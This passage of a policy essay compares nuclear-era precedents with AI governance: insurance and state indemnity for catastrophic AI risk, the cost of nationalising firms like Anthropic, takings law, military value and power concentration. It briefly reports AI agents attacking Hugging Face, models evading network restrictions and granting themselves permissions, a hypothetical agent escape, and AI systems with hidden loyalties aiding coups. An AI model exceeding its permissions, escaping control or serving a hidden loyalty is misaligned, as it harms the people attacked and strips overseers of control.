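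*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) narrows the proposal to catastrophic risks and one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so together they would have a reason to fund safety research that none would fund alone. Trout would bar companies from meeting the requirement with a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such an insurer could not act as an independent check. If developers did not form a mutual, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly.

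Trout's best evidence is that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers were much closer. This suggests that insurers can judge the risks of a new technology with little data. It is weaker evidence that they can judge the rarest accidents, since nuclear insurers never had to pay for losses above their policy limits. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, although he did this research before joining and without its funding.

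For losses beyond any insurer, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory state indemnity. The government would describe possible disasters and estimate the damage from each. Experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were. A developer would then pay a fee before each training run above a compute threshold. In the simplest version, a run with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would cost:

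$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million

If the chance were one in 1,000, the fee would be $1 billion, so the developer would save $900 million by making the run ten times safer. The early Price-Anderson fee depended only on a reactor's power, so it gave the owner no reason to operate the reactor more safely.

Trout would pay experts through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for getting honest estimates. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If 40 per cent of experts call a risk high when the group expected only 25 per cent to do so, those who called it high score well. In theory, honesty is the best strategy as long as most others are honest.

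Even honest estimates of risk can be wrong. In 1957 the experts who were willing to estimate the chance of a large reactor release differed by a factor of 10,000, and a fee based on such estimates would be just as uncertain. Developers would also want low fees, so they might understate their own risks. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, but the developer could then gain by exaggerating its competitors' risks. He therefore proposes that independent experts make up the vast majority of the panel, which would reduce the effect of this bias but would not make up for a lack of knowledge about the risks.

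AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a cheaper first step. The federal terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, and the government could do the same for AI disasters. The exercise would not provide any cover, but insurers might discover how much AI risk they already carry without having priced it.

### Objections to paying for AI disasters

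Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Cyber insurance offers some evidence for this. After an attack, insurers sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings might prove negligence. Trout accepts that this happens and proposes disclosure laws and liability without fault, which would reduce the incentive to hide mistakes.

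Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, objects to using public money to cover the worst losses, because companies would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the risk, and because AI is less clearly a public good than vaccines. According to Tran, few scholars favour full state cover unless the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits from it. A joint military project would meet that condition, as DuPont's work at Hanford did, so state control would strengthen the case for public indemnity.

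Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, stress that a liability cap limits what a company owes but not the harm it may do. They would still offer a cap as a reward to developers that document their safety work thoroughly and submit it for federal certification. This would improve on the 1957 cap on nuclear liability if certification were reliable, but verifying that a model will not deceive its users is harder than inspecting a reactor valve.

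All these schemes need a way to decide what counts as an accident and who caused it. A nuclear incident starts at a known site, instruments can track the radiation, and international nuclear law makes the operator solely liable. Even then, nobody can tell which cancers the radiation caused, and many countries allow thirty years for personal injury claims.

With AI, both the site and the operator may be unclear. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is probably liable, but Meta's responsibility is unsettled. Nuclear law would put all the liability on one of them. The local company might be unable to pay, while Meta might not know that the chatbot existed. An AI-assisted cyberattack raises a further problem because the attackers might have succeeded without AI.

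Trout's restriction to catastrophes would remove most of the small disputes. Tracing is also easier when a developer runs its own model and keeps records. OpenAI worked out within days that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. But the owner of an open-weight model keeps no records of what other people do with it.

If AI killed everyone, no payment scheme could work, because there would be no claimants, courts or insurers. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments could not pay for such a loss either. His fee might still discourage a dangerous training run, but it would work as a tax, and officials would have to put a price on the end of humanity. The only useful response to that kind of risk is to prevent the disaster by limiting or forbidding the work, which is a reason for strict control over whoever does it, including a state laboratory.

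### What a takeover would cost

By the end of the war the government had spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb and owned the plants, so the state monopoly created in 1946 took little from anyone. A state monopoly on AI would take much more from private owners. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at $1.5 trillion at the offering price and about $1.75 trillion at the close of trading that day.

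The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, normally the property's market value on the day of the taking. At its first-day price, Anthropic alone would cost roughly a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. If the Treasury borrowed that amount at 4.5 per cent, the interest would be about $79 billion a year. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which implies a yearly operating profit of around $7.4 billion, much less than the interest.

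Compensation would also depend on when the company was valued, since Anthropic's value fell by about $260 billion between late morning and the close on its first day of trading. If the government bought the whole business, it would take on the company's contracts too. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, and thezvi at roughly $800 billion. These commitments should not raise the compensation, since investors already allow for them in the share price, but the state would have to honour them or pay to escape them.

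Anthropic is also only one of the developers. Google's AI laboratory and xAI belong to larger companies, so they have no share price of their own. To take them over, Congress would have to either buy businesses it did not want, such as a search engine or a rocket company, or ask a court to value the AI part separately.

The state could take over AI companies more cheaply, but each method has a drawback. Schneier and Sanders would wait until the companies collapse, which could take years or never happen. Congress could take only the model weights, but the rest of the business would be worth little without them, and a court might award the owners most of the lost value. The state also could not compel the staff to stay. Much of the value investors see in Anthropic lies in models its researchers have yet to build, and those researchers could resign, as DuPont gave up Hanford.

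The public also has some claim to AI. Government grants paid for much of the early research on neural networks, and millions of people wrote the text that developers used to train their models. These contributions may justify a tax or a public shareholding, but they do not make the state the owner of the companies, whereas it already owned the plants in 1946.

### Taking a company or regulating it

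Regulation can cost the government nothing, even when it ruins the owner's business, while seizing the business can require compensation. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike and left their managers to run them on its behalf. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking, and that the government owed one owner for its losses. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them.

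A rule that goes too far can still count as a taking. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, whether it upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. An AI company would have a respectable argument if Congress banned the products on which its share price depends. But the company would still own its existing models and could sell them, and judges have long been reluctant to make the government pay for stopping something dangerous. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received no compensation when the state banned beer.

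The permit system in the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore probably cost the Treasury little, apart from the salaries of the new department. Forfeiture as a punishment would not normally require compensation either. If the government instead took a law-abiding company's weights for its own use, it would almost certainly have to pay the company.

A government could try to lower the price by regulating first and buying afterwards. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking itself, so a sham safety rule would not save money, though a genuine one might. Either way, existing ownership makes licensing cheaper than a government monopoly in 2026, the reverse of the situation in 1946.

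### The civilian uses a monopoly would give up

Nobody had a working power reactor in 1946, and doctors had no use for variola virus once smallpox was gone. AI, by contrast, already has paying customers. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and took in more than that in the third quarter alone. Revenue is only a rough guide to social value. It understates the benefit to the many customers who would pay more than they are charged, but it also leaves out harm to other people, such as victims of fraud committed with a model's help.

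State ownership would not have to end these uses. The Atomic Energy Commission supplied radioactive by-products to hospitals, and an AI agency could sell access to its models. But the Commission put weapons ahead of power stations, and an AI agency with military duties might likewise put them ahead of its civilian customers. In 1954 Congress gave up most of the government's reactor monopoly for civilian benefits that were still largely hypothetical, while those of AI are much easier to demonstrate.

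A monopoly limited to the most dangerous systems would avoid part of this cost. Businesses could keep the models they already use, and the state would hold only more capable ones. Smallpox drugs were developed under a similar arrangement, in which government scientists tested a company's product on a virus that the company never held. A drug company could send a research question to a state laboratory, which would run it on a powerful biological model and return the answer without sharing the weights.

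This works best if the dangerous systems have few uses, as variola does. Good candidates would be a version of a model without safeguards, or one that the government had trained on secret weapons data. The most capable general models are poorly suited because they are also what companies most want to sell. Anthropic's first-day value was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors are paying mainly for growth, much of which they expect to come from better models. thezvi reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic doesn't.

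A limited monopoly on frontier models would therefore take away much of the companies' value without affecting today's customers. The public's loss is uncertain. It might be only a modest delay if the state released each generation of models once it had found them safe. It could be much greater if officials kept the models for military use, or if nobody could agree on what "safe" meant.

### Why military value cuts both ways

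Military value is the feature behind the 1946 monopoly that frontier AI shares most clearly. Armed forces want AI for intelligence, planning and cyberattack, and they want to deny it to their rivals. A government may reasonably refuse to let a company sell such abilities to an enemy, or refuse to depend on a supplier that can withdraw them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was largely about such dependence.

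Plutonium had hardly any use outside weapons in 1946, whereas soldiers and accountants can use the same AI model. AI's military value can therefore justify secure contracts, export controls and a separate military model without requiring the state to own every model. The Pentagon already buys aircraft, satellites and software from private companies. The case for state ownership is stronger if one system would give its holder a decisive advantage, because no government would want to leave such a system with a contractor. Nobody has shown that any current model would give that advantage.

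Military value also gives the state a motive to take risks and to hide them. Hanford's operators released radiation because the government wanted plutonium quickly, and the Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon while helping to eradicate it. A state AI project in a race with China would face similar pressure to shorten its tests. If an AI agent escaped, officials could classify the incident, and might sincerely believe they were hiding a weakness from an enemy.

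Private companies conceal things too. Kierans and colleagues complain that outsiders can learn little about how developers test their models, and that a company might use its most advanced system internally for a long time before any regulator knew of it. But companies also face lawsuits, rivals and shareholders. The public learned of the July attack by OpenAI's agents because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it.

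Securities law also requires disclosure. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page filing concerned what might go wrong. Anthropic told investors, among other things, that models had evaded network restrictions and given themselves permissions they lacked. thezvi still thinks the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. That is a fair complaint about a document meant to sell shares, but a secret state laboratory would not have to publish even that much.

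### Who would hold the power

A government with a monopoly on plutonium could destroy cities, but it still needed people to collect taxes, guard prisons and break up protests, and those people could refuse. Many coups and crackdowns have failed because soldiers would not fire on a crowd or officials stayed at home. If AI systems could do enough of the work of these soldiers and officials, a leader who controlled the systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

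In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that coups could be made easier by AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties that inspectors cannot find, and small groups' exclusive access to the most powerful abilities. A state monopoly would write exclusive access into law and give the technology to the institution that already controls the police and the army.

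Those who favour public control reply that private ownership also concentrates power. Anthropic's chief executive and his six co-founders own about 10 per cent of the company, according to The Korea Times. thezvi expects them to largely keep control through a special class of share, and says that they and the employees together can overrule the trust set up to oversee the company's mission. Citizens cannot vote the founders out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also count company leaders among those who might use AI to seize power.

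The reply is right about the present, but it does not show that a single public owner would be safer. Several companies can compete with and expose one another, and a government can prosecute any of them. If the state runs the only frontier project, its courts and legislature must provide all the oversight, often without seeing secret evidence. Private control would become about as dangerous if one company got so far ahead that neither its rivals nor the government could check it. The government might then need to break up the company, license it strictly or perhaps take it over.

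A government that held such a system could divide control over it, as Truman did when he left civilians in custody of most of the atomic bombs that the armed forces might use. One agency could store the weights and another could approve each important use, with judges and legislators able to read the records. This would make misuse harder, but less reliably than it did for bombs, because an official could copy the weights without anything going missing.
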